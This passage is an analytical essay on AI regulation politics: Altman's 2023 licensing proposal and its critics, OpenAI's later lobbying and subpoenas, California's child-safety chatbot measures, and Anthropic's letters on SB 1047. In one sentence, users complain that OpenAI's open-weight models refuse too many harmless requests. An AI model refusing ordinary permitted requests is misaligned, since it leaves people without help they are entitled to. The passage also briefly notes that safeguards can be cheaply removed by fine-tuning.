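Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responded to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI or Google. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm, just as no manufacturer can build a computer that is useless to blackmailers. Developers could therefore comply with a rule requiring safe models only by withholding the full model from the public and offering a restricted service. People inside the company would still have the full model and could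 use it to build better ones faster than anybody outside could. Power would then concentrate in a few firms, and everyone who wanted a share of it would have a reason to steal the parameters or take over the organisations that held them. Howard wrote that a licensing board that decided who could build such technology would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

He wanted governments to regulate uses of AI instead, by holding people liable for the harm they cause and requiring disclosure, and sometimes audits, when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He also thought limits on computing power would be unenforceable, because gamers could pool their graphics cards to train a model and only surveillance of personal computers would stop them.

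The argument about concentration is the hardest to answer, because it holds even if the threshold is in the right place and the agency is honest. Altman had partly conceded it when he told Senator Cory Booker that only a few companies would be able to build the most advanced models. He said this had dangers but also benefits, such as having fewer companies to watch. Howard considered this concentration the main danger.

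Other parts are weaker. Howard argued that developing a model cannot be harmful because models do harm only when somebody uses them. But publication is the last chance to control an open-weight model, so a regulator who waits for a harmful use can act only against the user. The fact that parameters are easy to steal is also a reason to require better security, which was one of the duties Altman suggested for licensees. And the leading models still come from large data centres, which are much easier to find than gamers' home computers.

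### Moats and captured agencies

Christina Montgomery, IBM's witness at the hearing, disagreed with Altman. She asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring or elections, rather than for the technology itself. When Graham asked if the United States needed a new agency, she said that she didn't think so, and on licences she said only "some of them, potentially". Booker later questioned her, and she agreed that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency. IBM sells AI tools to other businesses, so rules on uses would leave more of the burden with its customers. In December 2023 IBM founded the AI Alliance with Meta to promote open development.

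Two people at the hearing raised the risk of regulatory capture without accusing Altman of seeking it. Marcus, who supported licensing, warned of rules that look like action but only "keep out the little players". Senator Josh Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead.

Critics outside the room were blunter. Knowledge Problem, an economics blog, attributed Altman's willingness to accept regulation to the possibility of raising rivals' costs. A writer for the free-market site Econlib called it rent-seeking, arguing that OpenAI could protect its profits more cheaply by having the government limit entry than by continually improving ChatGPT. Americans for Prosperity warned of "Sam Altman's regulatory moat" in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* and added that compliance costs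 would help China catch up.

Patrick Hedger, who ran the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, made a more careful version of the charge, one that matches Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers. Altman had told the senators that he owned no shares in OpenAI, and Hedger was willing to believe that his intentions were partly noble. But he told Fox Business that neither point mattered much, because others with a stake in OpenAI or in their own AI products would exploit a licensing regime they could afford and start-ups could not.

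Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, suspected hubris, arguing in Hardcore Software that a company asks for regulation because it believes it has a huge lead and knows where the technology is going. Early leaders, he wrote, are almost always wrong about where it is going. OpenAI provided an example in September 2024 when it released o1, a model that improved largely by reasoning for longer before it answered, which a threshold based on training computation does not measure.

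Altman answered the critics on social media within days. "Regulatory capture is bad," he wrote, "and we shouldn't mess with models below the threshold." He added that open-source models and small start-ups were obviously important. This was consistent with his testimony, but it addressed only the objection about small firms and not the concerns of people who wanted open models at the frontier.

### Ng and LeCun

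By the autumn, critics had shifted their accusation from the licence to the warnings behind it. In May, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. He thought combining this fear with licensing would produce terrible policy.

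In a post that same month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of massive corporate lobbying and of attempting regulatory capture. He warned that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI.

Both men had something to gain. Meta was giving away the Llama models, and a licensing requirement would have hurt it more than it hurt OpenAI. Ng ran a fund that builds AI start-ups. Their claim about motive also fits Altman poorly. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted his old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Altman wrote that in early 2015 and within weeks called for governments to regulate such systems, months before OpenAI existed and years before it had a product to protect. He can hardly have invented the fear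 to promote licensing in 2023, though it may have become more convenient by then.

### What the proposal cost OpenAI

The licensing proposal did OpenAI no harm in Washington at first and won it some goodwill. Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, which argued that the licensing plan wasn't ready. Even Marcus, who had just attacked OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, vouched for Altman's sincerity. OpenAI was also unlikely to have to comply soon, as Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules. The testimony was therefore weak evidence of sincerity by the standards of costly signalling, although the plan targeted OpenAI itself and exempted its smaller competitors.

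Any loss of developers over the proposal is hard to see in OpenAI's usage figures. In November 2023 the company said that two million developers were building on its models and that 100 million people used ChatGPT every week. The angriest critics preferred to run their own models, and many had never bought much from OpenAI.

Resentment over licensing is a poor explanation for OpenAI's later loss of business customers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated from a survey that OpenAI's share of the enterprise market fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 34 percent in 2024, while Anthropic's doubled from 12 to 24 percent. But Anthropic was also a closed company whose chief executive warned of catastrophe. Meta did win over many open-source developers with Llama 2 in July 2023, but it had begun releasing Llama models in February, before Altman testified, and developers could want a free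 model they could download without resenting OpenAI's proposal.

The clearest harm to OpenAI was to its reputation among open-source developers, though the hearing was only one of several causes. OpenAI had not released the parameters of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019, and in March 2023 it had refused to say how it built GPT-4. Many programmers already resented its name. After the hearing, they could make the stronger accusation that OpenAI wanted to stop others from being open as well, and reports a month later of its lobbying in Europe made that easier to believe.

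### What US policy kept

Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework in September 2023 that included licensing by an independent body, despite Hawley's doubts in May about captured agencies. Congress never enacted it. Biden's executive order in October required companies to notify the government when they trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold and to share the results of their safety tests. Like Altman's plan, the order used a threshold and testing, but it required companies to report to the government rather than get its permission. How much of this came from Altman is uncertain, since *Frontier AI Regulation* recommended similar measures, as did Marcus and others.

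Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) took nearly the same position. It called licensing impractical and anti-competitive but recommended binding standards and a dedicated regulator, which the order did not create.

The critics won on open-weight models. The order had told the Commerce Department to study these models, and in July 2024 the department recommended that the government monitor their risks but not restrict them for the time being. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and that July his administration's AI plan encouraged open-weight releases. Altman's position had also changed by May 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*, 2025).

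### OpenAI's open-weight models of 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. Days later, a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would publish its models' weights. He replied that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on this, though not all his colleagues agreed. Competition from DeepSeek seems to have influenced him more than the previous two years of criticism.

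OpenAI announced an open-weight model that spring and then delayed it twice. In July, Altman said the second delay was for more safety tests, because nobody can pull weights back once they are released. OpenAI now faced the same problem that had made licensing so threatening to open developers.

The two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, appeared on 5 August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell them. The smaller one could run on a good laptop. Before release, OpenAI trained the larger model further to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. It concluded that even this version stayed below its internal threshold for high risk, and outside experts reviewed the method. An agency licensing open-weight models would probably have to require a similar test. OpenAI showed that an open model can pass one, at least when the developer sets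 the threshold itself. Most open-source projects lack the specialist staff and computing power that OpenAI used for the work.

Developers gave the models a mixed reception. Many welcomed the permissive licence and the speed, and the models soon topped the popularity rankings on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis rated the larger one the most intelligent American open-weight model but ranked it below the best Chinese ones. Users complained that the models refused too many harmless requests and had too little general knowledge. On OpenAI's own test of questions about people, the larger model gave false answers 49 percent of the time, against 36 percent for o4-mini, a closed model of similar reasoning ability. The complaints were about quality and rarely mentioned the licensing proposal.

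OpenAI later wrote that most developers and open-source models should face minimal additional regulation. It has since asked again for national rules on frontier models, and now says they must avoid "entrenching incumbents". It also signed an industry letter in favour of open weights in 2026.

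## OpenAI's lobbying after 2023 and its credibility

When Altman asked senators to license the most powerful AI models, he gave reporters, officials and advocacy groups a standard for judging what OpenAI did next. They first applied it within days, in Europe.

### The EU AI Act

In May 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which puts strict duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters that the current draft would be overregulation. He said OpenAI would try to comply, but "if we can't comply with them, we will cease operations". Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner who in 2020 had told Facebook to adapt to Europe's rules, replied that the rules could not be bargained over. Two days after the threat, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*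 (2023) called this a U-turn.

The more lasting embarrassment came on 20 June, when *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. OpenAI's staff had met Commission officials in June 2022 and sent them a seven-page white paper that September. OpenAI argued there that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, should not count as high-risk merely because someone could use it in a high-risk way. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people might mistake its text or images for human work, arguing that labelling such content would be enough. It also wanted exceptions for modest uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, and freedom to update a model quickly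 for safety reasons without a long official assessment.

OpenAI got much of this. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave the makers of large general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, so nobody can say how much OpenAI's white paper contributed. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, complained that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted about its safety practices, but refused when anyone proposed making those practices the legal minimum.

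OpenAI answered that it had commented at the policymakers' request and supported the EU's goals. Its executives have since argued that supporting regulation does not oblige the company to support every bill, and that a company may change its position when circumstances change. In Europe the point about individual bills mostly holds. OpenAI wrote the white paper eight months before Altman's testimony and two months before it released ChatGPT, and GPT-3 was far weaker than the models Altman wanted to license. OpenAI also stayed in Europe and in 2025 signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The contrast between Altman's public statements and his staff's private ones is harder to defend. Altman spent that month touring capitals to call for global regulation, while a Commission official told TIME that OpenAI's staff had not said in their 2022 meeting what good regulation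 should look like.

### Why people punish the contrast

Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal, rather than for being inconsistent or weak-willed. Someone who condemns a misdeed implies that they don't commit it, and gains a good reputation as a result. People punish this deception when they discover it.

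The psychologists tested this in five studies. In one online study, 619 participants each read four scenarios, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. The results fit together as follows:

| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | Condemning a misdeed made a person seem more moral |
| 2 | Condemnation was more convincing than a direct claim to behave well |
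| 3 | People judged hypocrites more harshly than those who lied outright about their own conduct |
| 4 | People did not judge hypocrites negatively if they admitted to the misdeed they condemned |
| 5 | Admitting to an unrelated misdeed did not help |

The fourth result is the most useful for a company. Confession helped because it removed the false signal, even though the person's words and deeds still conflicted, so the inconsistency itself was not the offence. By this logic, OpenAI would have lost less credibility in 2023 if Altman had told his audiences that he wanted strict rules for future models and was asking the EU for lighter rules for current ones.

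Other psychologists, however, report in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that people who admit to a nuanced moral position can fare even worse than hypocrites. An executive may therefore prefer a simple call for regulation to an accurate list of conditions, even knowing that somebody may later find those conditions in a lobbying document.

Jordan and colleagues studied judgements of individuals. A company, unlike an individual, can employ a chief executive who wants rules and lobbyists who don't, so a contradiction may reflect internal disagreement rather than deceit. A call for regulation is also less direct than a condemnation, since it implies only that the speaker would accept being regulated. Still, the effect seems to carry over to companies at least partly. *Corporate Hypocrisy* (Wagner, Lutz and Weitz, 2009) found that consumers judged a firm more hypocritical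 when it announced its principles before being seen to break them than when it announced them afterwards. Neither group tested legislators or regulators, who deal with lobbyists every week and may be harder to shock.

### State laws and the 2025 testimony

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration its suggestions for a national AI plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, counted 781 AI bills introduced in American states that year. He proposed that companies work with the federal government on risks and capabilities "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, they would receive classified information about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. He gave SB 1047, a California bill that OpenAI had opposed in 2024, as an example of such a law.

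The argument that a company need not support every bill justifies OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, and even to 50 different sets of state rules, but not the rest of Lehane's proposal. In 2023 Altman had asked for a federal agency that could stop a release. Under Lehane's proposal, federal oversight would be voluntary and participants would be exempt from state rules on frontier security, so no law written for frontier models would have bound them.

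Lehane justified this by competition with China. Lehane wrote that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, and that DeepSeek's success showed the American lead was narrow. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites the submission as an example of companies using this rivalry to argue against regulation. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly for a lead to justify sacrificing safety rules, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That figure can support either side, because a delay of a few months also matters more when the lead is small. Abiri's better argument is that dangerous capabilities spread just as fast, so a country that gives up its safeguards may soon face adversaries with the same capabilities.

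Congress did not give OpenAI the protection it wanted. The House passed a bill with a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the Senate removed the ban. The Commerce Department did take up a smaller suggestion from OpenAI when it renamed its AI Safety Institute that June and made it the industry's main point of contact with the government.

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be if the United States copied Europe and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process, and Altman said it would be disastrous (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Cruz's wording invited that answer. Altman could have replied that a licence for only the most dangerous systems was different, but he didn't mention his earlier proposal. When asked whether the government's standards agency should set standards for AI, he said he didn't think it was necessary,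 though it could be helpful.

Altman gave a fuller answer to Senator Brian Schatz, who asked if self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, and that "some policy is good", but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works". He also called outside testers a critical part of OpenAI's process, which kept the testing from his 2023 plan, but he had dropped the permit.

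Altman's position had moved with the senators', and critics noticed at once. Goldman (2025) observed in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S* that Altman had brought up AI safety dozens of times in 2023 and now hardly mentioned it. Peter Wildeford, whose comments appear in *A live look at the Senate AI hearing*, pointed out that the senators had mainly discussed how to rein AI in under President Biden, but discussed how to build more of it under President Trump.

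Circumstances had changed by May 2025, but the changes did not answer Altman's 2023 argument about the danger of models beyond GPT-4, several of which OpenAI was now selling. A stronger Chinese competitor gave American companies more to lose from licensing, but it did not make the models any safer. In his remark to Schatz, Altman partly admitted that he had changed his mind. If he had also named the licensing plan and explained what was wrong with it, he would have come closer to the honesty for which participants forgave people in Jordan and colleagues' fourth study.

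The reversal did little damage to OpenAI's standing with the senators at the hearing, whom Goldman described as largely friendly and deferential. Customers do not seem to have minded either, since Altman testified that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, five times the figure for November 2023.

### Subpoenas to advocacy groups

OpenAI gave its critics in the AI safety movement a new grievance in August 2025, when a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from the company as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin was the general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees that was campaigning for SB 53, a California bill requiring frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Among other things, OpenAI wanted all his private communications about the bill.

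OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits as part of a lawsuit between the company and Elon Musk over its restructuring. Encode had filed a brief in the case supporting some of Musk's arguments. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that one of the subpoenaed groups was the Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee. Johnston said that OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring. In *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, he complained that insurers who had read about the subpoena then refused to cover the group.

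Calvin made the matter public in an online thread in October, accusing OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported on the thread the same day. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in OpenAI's policy work. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that he might be risking his career but that "this doesn't seem great", and warned against OpenAI becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

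Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are routine in litigation and that Encode's support for Musk raised fair questions about who was paying for it. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. That is a reasonable explanation for asking Encode whether Musk funded it (Encode and the Midas Project both said he did not), but a much weaker one for demanding Calvin's messages about a safety bill. The company's usual defences do not address Calvin's complaint, which was about how OpenAI treated people who supported a bill. A company can oppose a bill or seek to amend it without demanding its supporters' correspondence.

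Kwon said that OpenAI had never opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. In those comments, OpenAI asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. Companies that operate in many places have good reason to want such a rule, but Calvin feared that it would exempt OpenAI and other large developers from the law's main requirements. He was annoyed when Lehane later claimed that OpenAI had "worked to improve" the bill.

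Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not responded. The subpoenas drew more criticism of OpenAI, including public criticism from one of its own senior employees.

### The California measure on children's safety

In 2025 Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, backed a California bill to restrict chatbots for minors. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Newsom vetoed it that October. TechNet, a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, thanked him, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom sides with tech lobby in AI companion standoff*.

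Common Sense Media then planned to put the question to California's voters, whose decision the governor could not veto. OpenAI prepared a competing measure. Both measures included a clause that the one with more votes would prevail. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's measure mostly repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's included new bans.

On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required independent safety audits, and Lehane hoped that other states would copy it. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that Common Sense Media had given up an important clause from its original measure, which let private individuals sue. The state's attorney general would enforce the joint measure instead. Common Sense Media's head, James Steyer, said that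 competing measures would only have confused voters.

The change was valuable to OpenAI because families were already suing it. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025, alleged that ChatGPT had given him information about the method he used. By March 2026 at least seven families had sued over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, according to the privacy organisation EPIC (2026). That month EPIC and other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the whole measure. They said that it protected OpenAI instead of children, and that companies responsible for such harms should not write their own rules.

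The coalition promoting the measure then turned out to depend on OpenAI's money. The company had pledged $10 million, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*, which cited The Wall Street Journal. Several child-safety organisations had lent their names without knowing about the funding, and the leader of one nonprofit told the San Francisco Standard that the discovery left "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*.

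The funding was not completely secret, because the coalition's registered name in OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form for California's campaign finance regulator, includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". But few people read such forms, and the coalition reportedly left OpenAI's role out of its outreach and public materials. OpenAI's contact on the form was O'Leary, who had defended the subpoenas to other nonprofits as a way to expose conflicts of interest. Jordan and colleagues' theory predicts anger in a case like this, because OpenAI had demanded that others be open about their funding and then benefited when its own went unnoticed.

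The rules that became law came from the legislature. Newsom signed SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, and OpenAI publicly supported it that day (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026). Chatbot operators must determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child, assess risks before releasing a new chatbot to children, and have a plan for users in crisis. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can use a chatbot for at most an hour at a stretch and two hours a day (National Law Review, *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*).

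OpenAI's support for this law is better evidence of sincerity than Altman's 2023 testimony, because the bill was specific, bound OpenAI and was about to pass. Its time limits could also reduce how much teenagers use ChatGPT. But about two weeks before the legislature voted, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls and safeguards that users can't switch off, so it had already built part of what the law required. And three days before the vote, legislators narrowed the situations in which families could sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids' AI Chatbot Safety*, drawing on a Politico report, said that Altman had tried to speak to Newsom the week before. A person familiar with the matter denied that they had spoken directly, and there is no public evidence that Altman caused the amendment.

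OpenAI's defence holds up fairly well in this episode, since it could reasonably oppose the 2025 bill and support a different one a year later. Circumstances had also changed, but the lawsuits and the threat of a popular vote probably mattered more than any new discovery about chatbots and children. Raine's parents had already sued when Newsom vetoed the 2025 bill.

### Federal rules again

In 2026 Altman again called for outside control over frontier models. In the Financial Times, he proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that did not comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. The forum would be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which he and his co-founders had also invoked in May 2023. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in July that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google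 DeepMind all now wanted independent testing of frontier models before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous ones.

This is hard to reconcile with Altman's answer to Cruz, but the appeal to changed circumstances is most convincing here. Fear of cyberattacks had led the Trump administration to intervene in the release of new models twice that summer, the second time with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Models had become more dangerous, which was the condition Altman had set for licensing in 2023. OpenAI also now faced something like prior approval without settled rules. A company in that position may want a predictable process for purely commercial reasons, as Philip Morris did.

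Axios noted that the proposals also revived the fear of regulatory capture. Altman's version would reward compliance with access to American models, which suits OpenAI because it sells them. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was personally helping to fund a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections) that opposed candidates who favoured stricter AI laws. Congress had not enacted a licensing or certification scheme by early December 2026, so OpenAI had yet to show whether it would accept one it had not designed.

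## Anthropic and California's AI safety bills, 2024 and 2025

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophes caused by frontier models. Anthropic, which had not designed the bill, asked for changes, got some of them and gave the amended version qualified support, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed Wiener's lighter successor, SB 53, which became law. Anthropic's competitors mostly opposed SB 1047 and stayed out of the debate over SB 53.

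### What SB 1047 required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Llama 3.1 fell below that threshold.

The bill required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol, which is a plan for testing the model and managing its dangers. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a cyberattack on infrastructure or from criminal acts by a model with little human supervision. The bill forbade release if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside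 auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would have to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

Unlike the licensing plan Altman had proposed in 2023, the bill did not require developers to get a permit. Developers judged the risk themselves, and the attorney general could sue a company that failed to take reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law. A court would consider how good the company's protocol was, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with competitors' protocols. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent danger to the public, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and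 $30 million for a later one. A court could also award damages or order the company to stop.

### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July 2024, when the bill was stricter than this, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written. It promised to support it if legislators adopted all of its amendments, and said it "may or may not" do so if they adopted only some.

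Anthropic agreed with the bill's purpose and wrote that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue over poor precautions before anything had gone wrong. Its executives had spent months drafting a safety policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities, so Anthropic argued that officials who had never built a frontier model might require the wrong precautions.

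Under Anthropic's alternative, each developer would publish a safety plan and decide what it contained. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if a developer had no plan, ignored its plan or lied about it, or if disaster was imminent. If a flaw in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a terrorist had misused the model. Anthropic thought this should appeal to honest sceptics too, since they could ignore risks they didn't believe in, accepting liability if they were wrong.

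Liability is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, however, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. A hypothetical firm worth $20 billion that caused $200 billion of damage would pay at most a tenth of the damages, so it would have too little reason to prevent them. Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem, but Anthropic's proposal did not include it.

The committee amended the bill in mid-August. It dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). It also made the quality of a company's protocol relevant to whether the company had taken reasonable care, according to the supporters' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Anthropic had asked for all three changes,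 and Wiener told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the amendments took its concerns into account. But other companies had pressed for some of the same changes.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the new version of the bill was halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal (Anthropic, 2024). The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It saw the requirement to publish a safety plan and be honest about it as a major improvement, because nothing then stopped companies from making misleading statements about their plans or test results. It still worried that a state agency would write binding rules for auditors and that the attorney general could seek a court order before any harm had occurred. Amodei preferred a federal law in theory, but doubted that Congress would act in time, since he thought serious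 misuse might be only one to three years away.

The letter did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, but it went further than Anthropic had promised in July, because legislators had rejected many of the company's amendments.

### Opponents, supporters and the veto

OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill on the same day. Jason Kwon, who signed it, argued that the federal government should handle risks such as biological weapons because they concern national security, and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to giving state bodies the job of enforcement but did not claim that the safety duties were too heavy. Kwon also listed three federal bills that OpenAI supported,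 on the government's AI Safety Institute, access to research computing, and education. As he described them, none would have imposed a duty on a frontier developer.

OpenAI lost some credibility by taking this position. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two of the company's former researchers attacked the position in an open letter, pointing out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and was now opposing an actual bill.

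Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta warned that the bill could make California an unfavourable place to develop AI, according to ThePrint. The most detailed criticism came from Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers. Writing before the August amendments, it argued that the bill would burden start-ups while large companies have "armies of lawyers" to handle compliance, and that the rules favoured closed models over open ones.

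The argument about start-ups was weaker than it looked. One of the bill's thresholds, 3 × 10²⁵ operations, applied to the computing power someone used to modify a model the bill already covered. Andreessen Horowitz compared it with the power used to train models from scratch when it wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the threshold. Its warning that the bill would soon cover more models was better supported. It cited an estimate that training computation was growing 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate a successor to Llama 3.1 would pass 10²⁶ operations within a year. But such a model would come from a company like Meta, and few start-ups could spend $100 million on training one.

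Open-weight developers had a better case. Wiener had already changed the bill in June in response to their concerns about the shutdown rule, as MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* describes. The final version of the rule covered only copies the developer controlled. But developers still had to assess what might happen if someone modified a model after release, for example by removing its safeguards, which Lermen and colleagues had shown could be done cheaply. A developer that published the parameters of a dangerous model could therefore struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

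Elon Musk broke with most of the industry on 26 August and said California should probably pass the bill. He may have enjoyed taking the opposite side from OpenAI, which competed with his company xAI and which he was suing. But the bill would probably have applied to xAI too, because it was building one of the world's largest training clusters.

House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who opposed the bill, acknowledged that the August amendments improved it but still saw substantial problems. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

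The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), quotes Newsom's veto message on SB 1047 at length. Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on more evidence. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, that California had no role in matters of national security. None of Anthropic's amendments addressed his reasons for the veto, so a fuller endorsement from Anthropic might not have prevented it.

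### Did Anthropic weaken the bill or exploit it?

People who wanted a strong law blamed Anthropic for weakening SB 1047. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) reported that the state had taken Anthropic's advice and would have less power over AI labs as a result. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side Of The Story*, which is sympathetic to the bill, said that Anthropic "dithered" before publicly supporting it. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) said that the company had publicly opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed a far weaker bill.

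The letters confirm that Anthropic weakened the bill. It asked that the state have less power to punish careless companies before a disaster, and the legislature partly agreed. But the letters do not show that Anthropic wanted the bill to fail. It proposed specific changes, including one that would make it easier to hold developers responsible for a catastrophe, and then told the governor that the amended bill was probably worth having. Lansing's description fits the July letter but leaves out the August one.

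Critics suspected that Anthropic backed regulation to burden its competitors, a charge that the White House adviser David Sacks made after SB 53 became law. The August letter provides some support for this. Amodei called the cost of SB 1047 feasible for "companies like ours" and noted that some competitors still had no safety plan, so the bill would have required more new work from them than from Anthropic.

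But the July letter is hard to reconcile with a plan to shut out small firms. Anthropic asked the state to let an agency raise the size threshold, so that the bill would apply to fewer models over time. It also wanted anyone who modified an existing model to be exempt from the main duties unless they spent at least $10 million. A company hoping to raise small rivals' costs would have wanted the opposite. The documents therefore support the charge of weakening the bill much better than the charge of regulatory capture.

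### What SB 53 requires

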